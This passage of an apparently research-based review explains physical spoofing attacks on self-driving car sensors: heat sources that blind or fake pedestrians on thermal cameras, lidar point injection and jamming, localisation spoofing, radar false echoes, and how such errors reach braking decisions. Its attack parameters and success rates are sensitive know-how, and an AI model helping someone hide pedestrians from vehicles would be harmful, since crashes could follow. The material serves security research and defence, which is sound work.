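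Thermal cameras normally prevent this by limiting how many grey levels go to the most common temperatures. This protection fails when the scene's temperatures vary widely, which was the case in 19% or 32% of the images in a large collection of thermal driving scenes, depending on the camera's settings. The heat source can be anywhere in view, and in laboratory tests it still halved a pedestrian's brightness from 20 metres away.

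The researchers then drove towards a pedestrian at 40 kilometres per hour, starting 50 metres away, with the heat source beside her. All three detectors missed her in every image from one camera, a FLIR Boson. They missed her in 93% to 100% of images from the second camera and in 43% to 78% of those from the third. The Boson result is a worst case because the team had set that camera to imitate a scene with widely varying temperatures.

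Adding an ordinary camera did not reliably protect against the attack. In tests on recorded scenes, two fusion models received altered thermal images and unaltered colour images. Both had scored at least 0.94 out of 1 for detecting pedestrians before the attack, which lowered one score by 0.80 and the other by 0.31.

The second attack makes a false human figure appear in the thermal image. Thermal sensors drift as they warm up, so the camera regularly estimates a correction for each pixel and subtracts it from later images. If a hot object stays in view during this process, the correction includes some of the object's heat. After the object has gone, the camera keeps subtracting too much and leaves a dark shape in its place. Bhupathiraju and colleagues used a heat source with a human outline, and the false figure lasted until the next correction, typically a few minutes later.

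Detectors reported this phantom pedestrian in at least 92%, 84% and 55% of images from the three cameras while the car drove 500 metres at 40 kilometres per hour. The attacker did not have to follow the car, but first had to keep the heat source near the camera for between several seconds and more than a minute, only 50 centimetres away for two of the models. A stop at traffic lights might provide enough time. The phantom stays the same size and in the same place in the image, whereas a real pedestrian would look larger as the car approached. A tracker might therefore register the phantom as moving away at 40 kilometres per hour. The study did not test how a car would respond to the phantom.

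The third attack uses reflections inside the lens, which produce a ghost on the opposite side of the image from the heat source. For a source at (xₛ, yₛ) and a lens centre at (xₒ, yₒ), the ghost appears at (2xₒ − xₛ, 2yₒ − yₛ). Thermal lenses preserve the source's shape, so a human-shaped source creates a human-shaped ghost. With the camera still, at least one of the three detectors detected the ghost in every image. When the camera moved towards the source at only 2.5 kilometres per hour, the detectors detected it in 76%, 28% and 24% of images. The source had to be within 1 to 2 metres, which makes this attack impractical against normal traffic.

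### Less precise than print

Printed patterns give an attacker much finer control than any of these signals. A printer can set the colour of every part of a stop sign, whereas a laser stripe runs across the whole image and can vary only in height, width, colour and brightness. Heat sources can produce a recognisable outline, but only on a thermal camera and at very close range.

A printed pattern, such as a sticker on a sign, also moves with the object it is attached to, whereas an attacker using a laser has to move the stripe to follow the object through the image. A traffic light 3.5 metres above the camera appears 175 pixels above the image's centre line at 40 metres and 350 pixels above it at 20 metres. At 50 kilometres per hour, the attacker has about 1.4 seconds to move the stripe through those 175 rows while keeping the laser on the lens. The thermal survey finds a similar trade-off: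 heat patches require less knowledge of the camera than attacks on its processing, but more control over the scene.

An attacker needs less precision to imitate something simple. A traffic light is a coloured lamp, so a patch of coloured light can be enough to change how a car classifies it. Changing a 50 km/h sign to 80 requires a particular shape in a particular place, which is much easier to produce with a printed sheet than with a stripe or a burst of glare.

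## Injecting false returns into lidar

An attacker can mislead a lidar more precisely than a camera, because a lidar calculates the distance to each point from a single arrival time. If a false pulse reaches the receiver t seconds after the lidar fires, the lidar records a point at a distance of ct/2 in the direction it was aiming, where c is the speed of light. The false pulse must be stronger than the real echo to replace it. This is seldom difficult, because the echo loses most of its light on the way to the object and back, while the attacker's light comes straight from its source.

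### Why a relay can't create a nearby object

The simplest attack relays the lidar's own pulses: the attacker detects a pulse and sends a copy back. If the attacker is a metres away, the pulse takes a/c seconds to arrive and the copy takes just as long to return. If the attacker also waits δ seconds before sending it, the false point appears at

d = c(2a/c + δ)/2 = a + cδ/2.

The delay δ can't be negative, so the false point is never nearer than the attacker. An attacker 30 metres away who waits 100 nanoseconds puts a point 45 metres from the car. For a point at 10 metres, the false pulse would have to arrive 67 nanoseconds after the lidar fires. Light takes 100 nanoseconds to travel from the attacker to the car, so the attacker would have to send the pulse 33 nanoseconds before the lidar fires.

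The false points also lie in the attacker's direction, because a scanning lidar's pulse reaches the attacker only when the lidar aims that way. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (2023), consider relays of little use because a car would have to deal with the attacker before it reached the phantom.

An attacker can avoid both limits by predicting the scan. Many older lidars fire in a fixed order at fixed intervals. Someone who knows this pattern and detects one pulse can work out when the lidar will fire in other directions, then send false pulses in advance. This synchronised attack requires nanosecond timing and white-box knowledge of the sensor.

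### Moving points away or scattering them

A synchronised attacker can make an object appear by arranging false points in its shape. The attacker can also hide a real object by changing the distance at which its points appear. Most lidars discard points closer than a minimum range because very short flight times are hard to measure accurately. *You Can't See Me* (2022) describes an attack that moves an object's points closer than this minimum, so the lidar discards them. The paper also notes that manufacturers often publish the rotation speed and firing sequence that an attacker needs to know.

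An attacker can also hide an object without predicting the scan, because they only have to spoil the real measurements. One early method shone a strong continuous laser at the lidar, which raised the background until the echoes no longer stood out. It hid a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds.

Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues replaced the continuous beam with a rapid train of pulses. The attacker fires more often than the lidar does, so a false pulse arrives during every measurement. If the gap between false pulses is τ, each affected point lands at a random distance between zero and about cτ/2. Points that had formed a car end up scattered along the lidar's beams, and the lidar discards some as too close. This is a form of jamming, although each remaining point looks valid on its own. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform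 Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, with no structure left that software could use to recover the scene.

An unsynchronised attacker can therefore erase a pedestrian but can't draw one.

### From ten false points to six thousand

Jonathan Petit's group demonstrated the relay attack in 2015, from one metre away. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, reports that the false echoes could make real objects seem nearer or farther than they were. This is consistent with the formula above, because a false point can appear in front of a distant wall if the attacker is even closer to the lidar.

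In 2017, another team predicted the lidar's scan and placed false points closer to the lidar than its own equipment, but managed only about ten. Yulong Cao's team reached 60 in 2019. According to *A Survey on Security Attacks and Defense Techniques*, the team found that machine-learning detectors made a simple injection difficult. It therefore computed where to place the points to fool the detector, which also required white-box knowledge of the detector. The attack worked about 75% of the time and produced a false obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of a car running Baidu's Apollo software.

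A car directly ahead normally returns about 2,000 points, but a car mostly hidden behind other vehicles returns far fewer, and detectors have to recognise it too. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), by Jiachen Sun and colleagues, showed that an attacker could exploit this with at most 200 false points and without knowing how the detector works internally.

All these synchronised attacks targeted the same lidar, Velodyne's VLP-16. Later studies assumed that an attacker could reproduce any chosen pattern of points, but nobody had measured how accurately an attacker could do this.

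### Newer lidars and broken assumptions

In a study that appeared at a security conference in early 2024, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine lidars. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points across more than 80 degrees. Each point's distance varied by about 10 centimetres within a scan, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. The injected points could form a complete car, so an attacker no longer needed to exploit a weakness in the detector.

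However, the VLP-16 was the only one of the seven lidars tested into which the team could inject a chosen pattern. A slightly newer Velodyne model fires two lasers at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. The other five lidars used timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting, which kept the attacker from synchronising with them. The team could still inject points at random, from 28 on one model to more than 19,000 on another. The model with 28 points uses an unusual wavelength, and the team couldn't buy a strong enough laser to match it.

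If a lidar changes its firing time unpredictably by Δt, the false point moves by cΔt/2. Across five lidars with this feature, the typical shift ranged from 1.5 to 110 metres. Even a 1.5-metre shift would stretch a false car along the line of sight until it barely resembled a car.

The team then simulated these errors and tested whether detectors would still report a car. Without timing randomisation, the phantom fooled five detector designs 80% to 100% of the time. Randomisation lowered the average to between 16% and 34%. These figures generously count any detection that overlapped the phantom's position as a success.

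Training data made an even larger difference than the design. One detector trained on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data, reported the phantom every time, however strong the randomisation. Apollo's version of the same detector reported it only 10% of the time on average. The nuScenes version could recognise a car from as few as ten points, which makes it easy to fool with a phantom but hard to blind to real cars. Apollo's version lost real cars more easily. Adjusting a detector to resist one kind of attack may therefore make the other kind easier.

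Newer lidars also stopped the synchronised hiding attack. One of them measures distances down to zero, so an attacker cannot push points below its minimum range. The unsynchronised attack still worked against most of the newer lidars. In an outdoor test, it hid five real cars from Apollo's detector in all 100 frames over ten seconds.

To find out whether this would cause a crash, the team simulated a car running Apollo at 40 kilometres per hour towards a stationary saloon. When the attack began 10 metres before the saloon, the car almost always stopped in time, presumably because it was already braking. When it began 18 metres or more before the saloon, the car crashed in all ten trials with three of the four lidars modelled. The car never crashed with the fourth, which has pulse fingerprinting. The attack removed only about 100 points from that lidar's scans, which sometimes fooled the detector,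 but probably not for long enough to make the tracker lose the saloon.

The study found that the relay could be useful against flash lidar, which lights up a wide area at once instead of scanning it with a narrow beam. This lets an attacker relay pulses that cover many directions. On one such lidar, this moved an entire row of points far into the distance. The attacker still couldn't create a nearby phantom but could hide what was really there.

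Some newer research keeps the older assumptions. *ATLAS* (2026), a set of simulated attacks for testing lidar perception, treats injecting thousands of points from the roadside as practical because scan patterns are publicly available. This is true of lidars with a fixed pattern, but the published pattern isn't enough to inject a convincing fake car into a lidar with strong timing randomisation.

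### A car at 60 kilometres per hour

Almost all these experiments used a stationary lidar a few metres away. The fastest earlier test on a moving lidar reached 5 kilometres per hour, with the attacker at most 10 metres away. At 100 metres, a laser aimed one degree off misses by 1.7 metres, so it was unclear whether an attacker could keep a laser on a lidar in normal traffic.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built equipment that finds and follows a lidar automatically, and presented their results in February 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. On a closed private road, a person drove a car with a lidar on its roof towards the attacker. A pedestrian stood 10 metres from the equipment and 2 metres from the lane. The team made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 kilometres per hour.

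The attack started when the car was about 110 metres away. The published success rates cover only the period after the car was 70 metres from the pedestrian and had reached its intended speed. The researchers ran a detector on the recorded point clouds, and the results didn't affect how the car drove.

The team tested two newer lidars. The Livox Horizon uses timing randomisation, and the team attacked it with the unsynchronised method. The Hesai AT128 uses pulse fingerprinting, so the team concentrated its attack pulses on the part of the scan that contained the pedestrian, where some would match the lidar's fingerprint by chance. The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The attack figures are from runs at 60 kilometres per hour, while the figures without an attack aren't broken down by speed.

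| Distance to pedestrian | Horizon, attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, attack | AT128, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 0–10 m | 85% | 50% | 27% | 68% |

The Horizon results support the study's main claim that the attack succeeds at least 96% of the time until the car is 20 metres from the pedestrian. A car travelling at 60 kilometres per hour needs that distance to brake, not counting reaction time. If it took half a second to react, it would travel another 8 metres, so it would have to detect the pedestrian at 28 metres to stop in time. Higher speeds didn't make the attack less effective.

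The sample is small, however. At 60 kilometres per hour, a car covers 10 metres in 0.6 seconds. If the lidar scans ten times per second, four runs produce only about 24 scans between 20 and 30 metres, and a rate of 96% means the detector found the pedestrian in one of them. One detection would probably not be enough for a tracker that requires several.

The AT128 success rates greatly overstate the attack's effect. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without the attack. The attack made a clear difference only at longer distances, where the detector normally worked better. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop at closer range to scans in which their equipment didn't pick up the lidar's light and so didn't fire.

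In a separate outdoor test, a car 12 metres from another lidar with fingerprinting, the Hesai XT32, went undetected 98% of the time for 15 seconds. The XT32 had prevented every crash in the earlier simulation. Fingerprinting of that strength can therefore fail against an adaptive attacker, although the car in this test was stationary.

For the unsynchronised attack, the attacker needs to know the lidar's wavelength and its height above the road, but not its scan pattern. The attack on fingerprinting also requires a rough idea of when the scan will pass over the target. In both cases, the researchers assumed a straight, flat road.

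The researchers also tried an appearing attack at 60 kilometres per hour, injecting a false wall into the readings of an older Velodyne lidar with a predictable scan. Faking a wall doesn't require separate control of every point. Between 20 and 30 metres from the wall, the lidar recorded an average of about 1,000 false points across 10 degrees. At 50 to 60 metres, it recorded about 250 across 3 degrees. A car might not detect the wall until it was close, and would then have to brake hard.

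*Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) describes hiding attacks as the more dangerous kind because they are more likely to cause fatal collisions. As with road signs, hiding attacks have to last longer, because a pedestrian has to stay hidden until it is too late for the car to stop.

### A collision at walking speed

The same team ran a closed-loop test on a small driverless vehicle controlled by Autoware. The vehicle carried the older Velodyne lidar, and its software detected obstacles by grouping neighbouring lidar points instead of using a neural network. The researchers put an inflatable, SUV-sized mock car in the vehicle's path and limited its speed to 5 kilometres per hour to avoid damage.

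Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres from the mock car. During the unsynchronised attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it. At the test's low speed, even a vehicle with poor brakes can stop within a metre, so the attack had to hide the mock car almost until contact. The low speed made the attack harder in this respect, although it also made the vehicle easier to aim at.

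In the test of the appearing attack, the vehicle drove at 15 kilometres per hour, the highest speed the test road allowed. It stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there until the attack ended.

No test has yet combined high speed with software control. The car at 60 kilometres per hour had a human driver, and the vehicle that crashed under software control was moving at walking speed with a lidar from 2017. Sato and colleagues expect the crash to be possible at higher speeds. According to Zhang and colleagues, a hidden object leads to a collision if the lidar dominates sensor fusion and the object stays hidden almost continuously at close range. A robotaxi that gives more weight to its cameras or radar might still brake. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes how attackers could respond by combining known attacks on each sensor to mislead the camera and lidar together.

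The results may not apply to every lidar on the road. The 2024 study excluded Waymo's own lidars, because they aren't for sale, and models that use a continuous beam of changing frequency. Before publishing the 2025 study, the team informed five lidar suppliers and eight companies developing automated driving. Sato and colleagues said in their conference slides that one car manufacturer asked for more time to investigate. They put the cost of the device at $2,300, plus about $10,000 for laboratory instruments, and said building it took considerable engineering effort.

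### Electromagnetic interference

As with cameras, an attacker can disturb a lidar's circuits with radio waves. Jin, Jiang and colleagues tested this on five commercial lidars in *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) and found four effects: small distance errors, missing points, false points and a complete shutdown.

Strong interference can make points disappear in two ways. It can overload the receiver until it no longer registers the real echo, or it can disturb the sensors that monitor the lidar's own condition. Lidars are designed to discard measurements or switch off if something seems wrong, such as a stuck motor that could keep the laser pointed at one spot and endanger someone's eyes. During one attack, the VLP-16's temperature reading, normally about 40 degrees, jumped between −200 and 150 degrees, and the lidar then treated its measurements as invalid.

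The researchers distinguished the two causes by gradually reducing the interference. Points lost to an overloaded receiver came back little by little, while points removed by the fault protection all returned at once when the monitoring sensor recovered.

Interference removed points from all five lidars, but only some of the points from three. It shut down two models until someone restarted them. The attacker had to be within 30 centimetres of one and 50 centimetres of the other, but the effect could continue after the car had driven away.

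By synchronising the radio interference with the scan, the team injected more than 16,000 false points into the VLP-16, in almost every direction. It also drew the shape of a pedestrian on this lidar and one other. Jin and colleagues list the second lidar as having timing randomisation. According to the 2024 study, such randomisation makes it virtually impossible to inject a chosen pattern. The protection may depend on how much a lidar varies its timing.

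The distance errors were much less serious. Interference moved points by up to about 10 centimetres, and the five detectors tested in simulation kept more than 92% of their normal accuracy.

Hiding attacks that use interference need far less careful aiming than those that use a laser. From one metre away, the antenna could point about 35 degrees to the side of the lidar and still hide a car. But the longest successful distance was only 5.5 metres, compared with tens of metres in the laser experiment. In tests with the lidar moving at less than 10 kilometres per hour, a car following closely behind stayed hidden in 87% of 500 frames. An attacker at the roadside succeeded in 84% of 200 frames as the victim's car turned. The moving tests measured only what the detector reported, and the team didn't test a commercial self-driving car.

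### Misleading the car about its own position

Many self-driving cars also use lidar to work out where they are. The software aligns each new point cloud with an earlier one or with a stored map, and the shift that gives the best fit shows how far the car has moved. This is called scan matching. In a simple version, the software looks for the rotation R and the shift s that minimise

Σ ‖Rpᵢ + s − qᵢ‖²,

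where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the point it is matched with in the earlier one. If false points are among them, the best fit is a compromise between the real surroundings and the false ones.

Suppose a false wall fills 80 of the 360 degrees around the car and moves 50 centimetres between scans. If the points are spread evenly and the software gives them equal weight, its estimate of the car's movement will be wrong by about 11 centimetres. Seven such errors in the same direction add up to 78 centimetres, enough for the car to leave a highway lane. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) cites a limit of 29 centimetres for ordinary roads.

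Real systems are harder to mislead, because they reject pairs of points that are too far apart and often combine lidar with motion sensors. Earlier attacks that changed the estimated position in real time, including SLAMSpoof (2025), were limited to places with few distinctive features. A false wall may be the clearest shape in a scan of an open road, but near buildings the scan also contains many real walls and corners that conflict with it.

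D-SLAMSpoof increases the false wall's influence on simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), the task of building a map while working out one's position on it. The attack shapes the wall to push the position estimate consistently in one direction, whereas the errors from a simple curved wall partly cancel. It also moves the wall between scans, by little enough that the software still accepts the matches. The attacker needs one roadside device and must know the car's route and the lidar's specifications, but doesn't need to know the software.

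Nagata and colleagues simulated attacks from 100 places along each of three recorded routes, using three scan-matching programs, and compared D-SLAMSpoof with a stationary curved wall. They also carried out a real attack in surroundings with many features. D-SLAMSpoof disrupted the position estimate of a widely used program that combines lidar with motion sensors, while the older methods had no effect on it.

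The attack depends on forming a wall of a chosen shape from false returns, so a lidar that varies its timing a lot would probably resist it. But the attack could send a car with a predictable lidar scan off course even if every nearby pedestrian and vehicle remained visible, because the car would misjudge its own position and steer accordingly.

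## Injecting false echoes into radar

A car radar calculates distance from a frequency, so an attacker can falsify the distance by delaying the signal that returns to the radar or by changing its frequency. Changing the frequency also alters the object's apparent speed.

### Delay, frequency and speed

The beat frequency is 2RS/c, where R is the distance and S is the rate at which the chirp's frequency rises. The tone for the pedestrian 30 metres away was 6 megahertz. Suppose an attacker standing beside her returns a copy of the chirp 100 nanoseconds late. The transmitted frequency rises by another 3 megahertz in that time, so the tone is 9 megahertz and the radar reports an object at 45 metres. An extra 100 nanoseconds adds 15 metres whatever the value of S, as it does with lidar.

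A copy returned without delay but 3 megahertz lower has the same effect. A copy 3 megahertz higher reduces the tone to 3 megahertz, so the false object appears at 15 metres, closer than the attacker. A delay alone can't do this, for the same reason that a lidar relay can't create a point nearer than itself.

A frequency shift of Δf also changes the phase from one chirp to the next, which the radar uses to measure speed. The apparent speed changes by λΔf/2, where λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of 4 millimetres, a shift of 5 kilohertz adds 10 metres per second (36 kilometres per hour) to the apparent speed but changes the apparent distance by only 2.5 centimetres.

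A single frequency shift therefore changes both the measured distance and the measured speed. Vennam, Jain and colleagues call this coupling in *mmSpoof* (2023). By the formula, the 3-megahertz shift that changes an object's apparent distance by 15 metres should also change its apparent speed by 6,000 metres per second. The radar can't measure such a speed, because a full turn of phase looks the same as no change. Its reading depends only on the phase left over after the full turns, and could be any speed within its range. Vennam and colleagues set distance and speed independently by changing the distance in steps that add only full turns, then making a much smaller adjustment to set the speed. On their test radar, the steps were about 30 centimetres, too small to matter on a road.

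### Matching the waveform and the motion

A false echo forms a clear peak only if its frequency rises at the same rate as the victim's chirp, so that the difference between the two frequencies stays constant. If the attacker's rate is 1% too low, the difference drifts by 9 megahertz during a 30-microsecond chirp, which smears the echo across 45 metres. A filter removes most signals with a larger mismatch. Hunt, Angell and colleagues put the filter's usual limit at 10 to 20 megahertz in *MadRadar* (2023).

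Timing is equally strict for an attacker who transmits new chirps. With a limit of 15 megahertz, a false chirp has to arrive within half a microsecond of the start of the radar's own chirp. The radar also receives only while it is transmitting, which is just over 1% of the time in an example from *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (Ordean and Garcia, 2022). Even if the false chirp arrives in time to be detected, an error of 20 nanoseconds puts the phantom 3 metres from where the attacker wanted it.

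The phantom's speed also has to match its change in distance. A car that closes from 60 to 40 metres in two seconds is approaching at 10 metres per second, and the radar measures this speed from the phase in every frame, the group of chirps that makes up one measurement. If the attacker changes only the delay, the phantom gets closer from one frame to the next while the radar measures no approach speed. Komissarov and Wool (2021) point out in *Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (FMCW is frequency-modulated continuous wave, the chirp method) that the radar can detect this contradiction with a simple comparison. Signal strength can also reveal a phantom if it doesn't rise steeply as the phantom gets closer.

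### Replica transmitters

In Komissarov and Wool's attack, the attacker drives ahead of the victim with a modified radar facing backwards. The radar uses the first few chirps of each of the victim's frames to synchronise, then transmits its own copies of the chirps with a chosen delay and phase. The attacker needs to know the victim's waveform in advance and to measure the victim's distance and speed.

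The researchers imitated a car braking hard and a car accelerating away, 15 times each. In the braking test, the reported distance fell from 60 metres to zero in about 3.5 seconds, and the reported speed changed at a matching rate. The readings followed the intended curves to within roughly the radar's resolution. That resolution was coarse because the chirp covered only 28 megahertz, so the radar could separate objects only if they were more than 5.4 metres apart (by the formula c/2B).

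The attacker and the victim were both software-controlled radios on a bench, connected by cables, so the attacker didn't have to pick up the victim's signal through the air or compete with echoes from real objects.

Sun, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Who is in Control?*, had already sent replicas through the air to a radar on a research car, a Lincoln MKZ. They also knew the waveform. Their equipment worked up to 26 metres away if it was within about 10 degrees of the direction the radar faced.

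A phantom from a single transmitter appears in the direction of that transmitter. Sun and colleagues avoided this limit by placing one transmitter on each side of the radar's view and sending related signals from both. The radar merged the signals into one object between the transmitters. Changing the power of one transmitter moved the phantom from 3 to 7 degrees off centre. At 40 metres, this moved it 2.8 metres sideways, most of the width of a lane.

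### Reflecting the radar's own signal

The mmSpoof device receives the victim radar's signal, shifts its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back, rather than generating its own chirps. This makes mmSpoof a direct attack, unlike the passive tags and metasurfaces described earlier. The device doesn't need to be synchronised with the radar, because the reflection stops when the radar pauses and changes frequency when the radar does. The attacker doesn't need to know the waveform beforehand, but the device has to measure it to calculate the right shift.

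In the main road test, the victim radar was on a moving Toyota Camry and the device stood on a tripod. The team tried to add 30 metres to the measured distance and 2 metres per second to the speed, and used a lidar to record the true values. Across more than 400 measurements, the median error was 1.8% for distance and 2.7% for speed. The median distance error would misplace a phantom at 30 metres by about half a metre, and the largest, about 7%, would misplace it by about 2 metres.

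The device can't change the direction in which the phantom appears. It can make a car in the next lane seem closer, but can't make it seem to be in the victim's lane.

### Learning the waveform by listening

MadRadar transmits replicas of the victim radar's signal without being given the waveform in advance. It records six frames, estimates how fast the chirps rise in frequency and how often they repeat, and predicts when the next frame will start. It still needs the position and speed of the victim and of any real object it hides.

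Hunt and colleagues first simulated attacks on two typical car-radar configurations. More than 90% of the attacked frames contained a successful phantom. In nine out of ten of those frames, the phantom was within about 1.3 metres of the intended distance. A few attempts missed by much more, which raised the average error to 4.3 metres for one configuration.

The physical prototype was less accurate. In 90% of trials, the distance was within 9.7 metres of the target and the speed within 1.8 metres per second. The prototype could control its timing only in steps of about 40 nanoseconds, or 6 metres of distance. A simulation of the same hardware predicted slightly larger distance errors than the team measured. This makes the simulation more credible, but the prototype worked at 1.5 gigahertz, about a fiftieth of the frequency that car radars use. The researchers say that converting the signals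 to the higher band would cost tens of thousands of dollars.

### False, shifted and hidden objects

An attacker needs to create only one extra peak to add a false object. Shifting a real object is harder because the radar separates echoes from different distances, so a strong false peak at 60 metres doesn't necessarily remove the real one at 30 metres. Komissarov and Wool assume that the attacker's signal would overpower the real echo, but the cable in their experiment carried no real echo, so they couldn't test this. MadRadar shifts an object by hiding it and adding a false one elsewhere at the same time.

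An attacker can hide a real object by raising the radar's detection threshold. Many radars compare each reading with the average of its neighbours, so the threshold rises in cluttered surroundings. Suppose a car's echo has a strength of 20, the background is 1 and the threshold is ten times the average. The threshold is then 10, so the radar detects the car. If an attacker adds 3 to every reading in that area, the car's reading rises to 23 but the threshold rises to 40, and the radar misses the car.

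Ordean and Garcia used noise to raise the detection threshold across the radar's whole view. A detector that sets the threshold by averaging neighbouring readings then missed every real object, but one that ranks those readings still found a metal reflector designed to return a strong echo. Hunt and colleagues concentrated the clutter around a single object, so the overall noise level barely rose. They demonstrated this only against the averaging detector.

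In one outdoor trial, a car was driving away from the radar at about 9 metres per second. The radar stopped detecting it as soon as the attack began, when the car was 50 metres away. In another trial, the attacker and the victim were both driving. The attacker's car was pulling away, but the victim's radar reported it approaching and didn't detect its true position until the attack ended.

Close objects were harder to hide, as with the metal tiles in the earlier section. In simulations with the attacker 75 metres away, the attack worked mainly on objects more than about 25 metres from the victim, because the real echo from nearer objects was stronger than the attacker's signal. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour could still stop for an obstacle that reappeared at 25 metres. At 100 kilometres per hour, it would need about 48 metres for braking alone.

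Plain jamming, which floods the radar's frequency band with strong noise, is easier to detect than false echoes. But detecting interference doesn't prove an attack, because ordinary car radars also interfere with each other. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars*, simulated traffic in which every vehicle had a radar and found that this interference created a high risk of malfunction in dense traffic.

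### Moving vehicles and production radars

None of these injection experiments attacked a production radar installed by a carmaker. Ordean and Garcia used the most similar hardware, a 77-gigahertz unit that the car industry uses to test driver-assistance systems, but the radar was stationary and the attacker was only 4 metres away. An earlier team had tried to spoof a car's radar with laboratory waveform generators, but Sun and colleagues describe the result as simple noise that the radar could easily detect.

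| Design | Waveform known in advance? | Radar attacked | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadside replicas (2020) | Yes | 60 GHz unit on the roof of a research car | Victim at about 16 km/h; attackers stationary |
| Replica over a cable (2021) | Yes | Software radio at 1 GHz | None |
| Replica without synchronisation (2022) | Yes | 77 GHz test unit | None |
| Modulated reflection, mmSpoof (2023) | No | 24 GHz development unit | Victim moving in some tests; attacker stationary |
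| Black-box estimation, MadRadar (2023) | No | Software radio at 1.5 GHz | Both vehicles moving in one test |

The tests involving motion and those using realistic hardware therefore come from different studies. The frequencies matter because a method that works at 1.5 gigahertz needs much faster and more expensive electronics to produce the wide chirps of a modern car radar.

### Imaging radar

Very few studies published in 2025 or 2026 appear to test false signals against a car's imaging radar, which also measures height and is used on Waymo's newest vehicles. One of the closest, *Adversarial Robustness of Near-Field Millimeter-Wave Imaging under Waveform-Domain Attacks* (2026), covers short-range imaging, where the conditions are different.

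A convincing phantom should be harder to create on a radar with fine angular resolution. If the radar can separate directions one degree apart, a car 1.8 metres wide covers about five of them at 20 metres. A single transmitter sends its signal from one direction, so the phantom would look like a point or a narrow post. Vennam and colleagues accept that a high-resolution radar with advanced perception software could recognise their phantom as false. An attacker might use several antennas, as Ordean and Garcia did to create a group of false objects at different angles, but nobody seems to have shown that this can imitate a whole car on an imaging radar.

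According to *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026), 4D radars still produce sparser and less complete point clouds than lidar, so software has less of an object's shape to check. Their higher resolution also gives less protection against attacks that hide objects, because clutter that buries a real echo doesn't have to resemble an object.

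## When a false detection changes what the car does

Most of the experiments so far ended with a false reading or a false detection. To change how the car brakes or steers, the error has to get through fusion, tracking, prediction and planning, any of which can discard it, pass it on or make it worse. The error also has to last. At 60 kilometres per hour and ten frames per second, a car moves 1.7 metres between frames, so a one-frame error is over before the car has travelled half its length. A two-second error spans 33 metres, more than the roughly 20 metres the car needs to brake to a stop.

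### A graph of how errors spread

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 121 papers on sensor attacks and defences for cars, drones and ground robots. They draw each attack as an error-propagation graph, which runs from the attacker's action through errors in the car's software to a physical consequence, such as a collision. Each arrow in the graph has a condition that must be met for one step to lead to the next. For example, a false car in the lidar's detections enters the fused list only if the lidar outweighs the other sensors.

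Whether an error meets these conditions depends on its attributes, mainly the three in this table.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | The attacker doesn't control the error | The attacker aims for a particular error, with considerable uncertainty | The attacker controls the error exactly and reliably |
| Continuity | The error lasts one frame | The error affects several frames but not consistently | The error occurs in every frame |
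| Distance | The false or missing object is close enough to need an immediate response | It is nearby and will matter soon | It is too far away to affect the car directly |

A set of rules links the attributes to the software. If an attack works in fewer than 90% of frames, its continuity can't be rated above the middle level. Tracking can then raise the rating to the highest level, because a tracker fills gaps between detections. Prediction can turn an error at medium distance into a close one by extending an object's path towards the car. Hard braking or a collision requires a close error and a moving car.

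These ratings are expert judgements. Two specialists drew each graph independently and then settled their differences. Fifteen security researchers later checked graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the graphs handle uncertainty. Readers can therefore use a graph to see where an attack might fail, but not to estimate how often it will.

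### A ghost car ahead

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with an attacker who injects lidar points to create a car that isn't there. Putting the fake car directly in front of the victim could make the planner brake at once, but this is difficult within about 5 metres, where a real car returns very dense points.

The second approach starts farther away and relies on the ghost's apparent motion. Suppose the car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour and a ghost appears 30 metres ahead, moving at the same speed. The car does not need to brake hard. The attacker then brings the ghost 1.5 metres closer in each frame. After four frames the gap is 24 metres, and the tracker estimates that it is closing at 15 metres per second. The prediction module extends this motion and predicts a collision in 1.6 seconds.

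To avoid the ghost, the car would have to decelerate at about v²/2d, where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. That is 4.7 metres per second squared, roughly two thirds of the braking needed to stop from 60 kilometres per hour in 20 metres. The car brakes hard even though the attacker never placed a point closer than 24 metres.

This approach needs less accuracy at close range but more consistency over time. In the best lidar injection described earlier, the false pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans, which produces a speed error of 3.5 metres per second when speed is measured between two consecutive frames. Over five frame intervals, the error falls to about 0.7 metres per second if the shifts don't accumulate, so the ghost's motion becomes believable only if the attack continues for several frames.

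Zhang and colleagues think existing techniques can achieve the multi-frame spoofing required. That is true of older lidars with a predictable scan, but randomised timing would disrupt the smooth motion that the second approach depends on.

### Where errors fade and where they grow

A tracker makes hiding attacks harder to sustain. If an attack hides a pedestrian in 90% of frames, the car still detects her in about two of every 20. At 60 kilometres per hour, it travels 33 metres over those 20 frames. Two well-spaced detections may be enough to keep her on the tracker's list. Attacks on prediction also have to last. In earlier work, Zhang found that sustaining a prediction error for six frames was much harder than causing one in a single frame.

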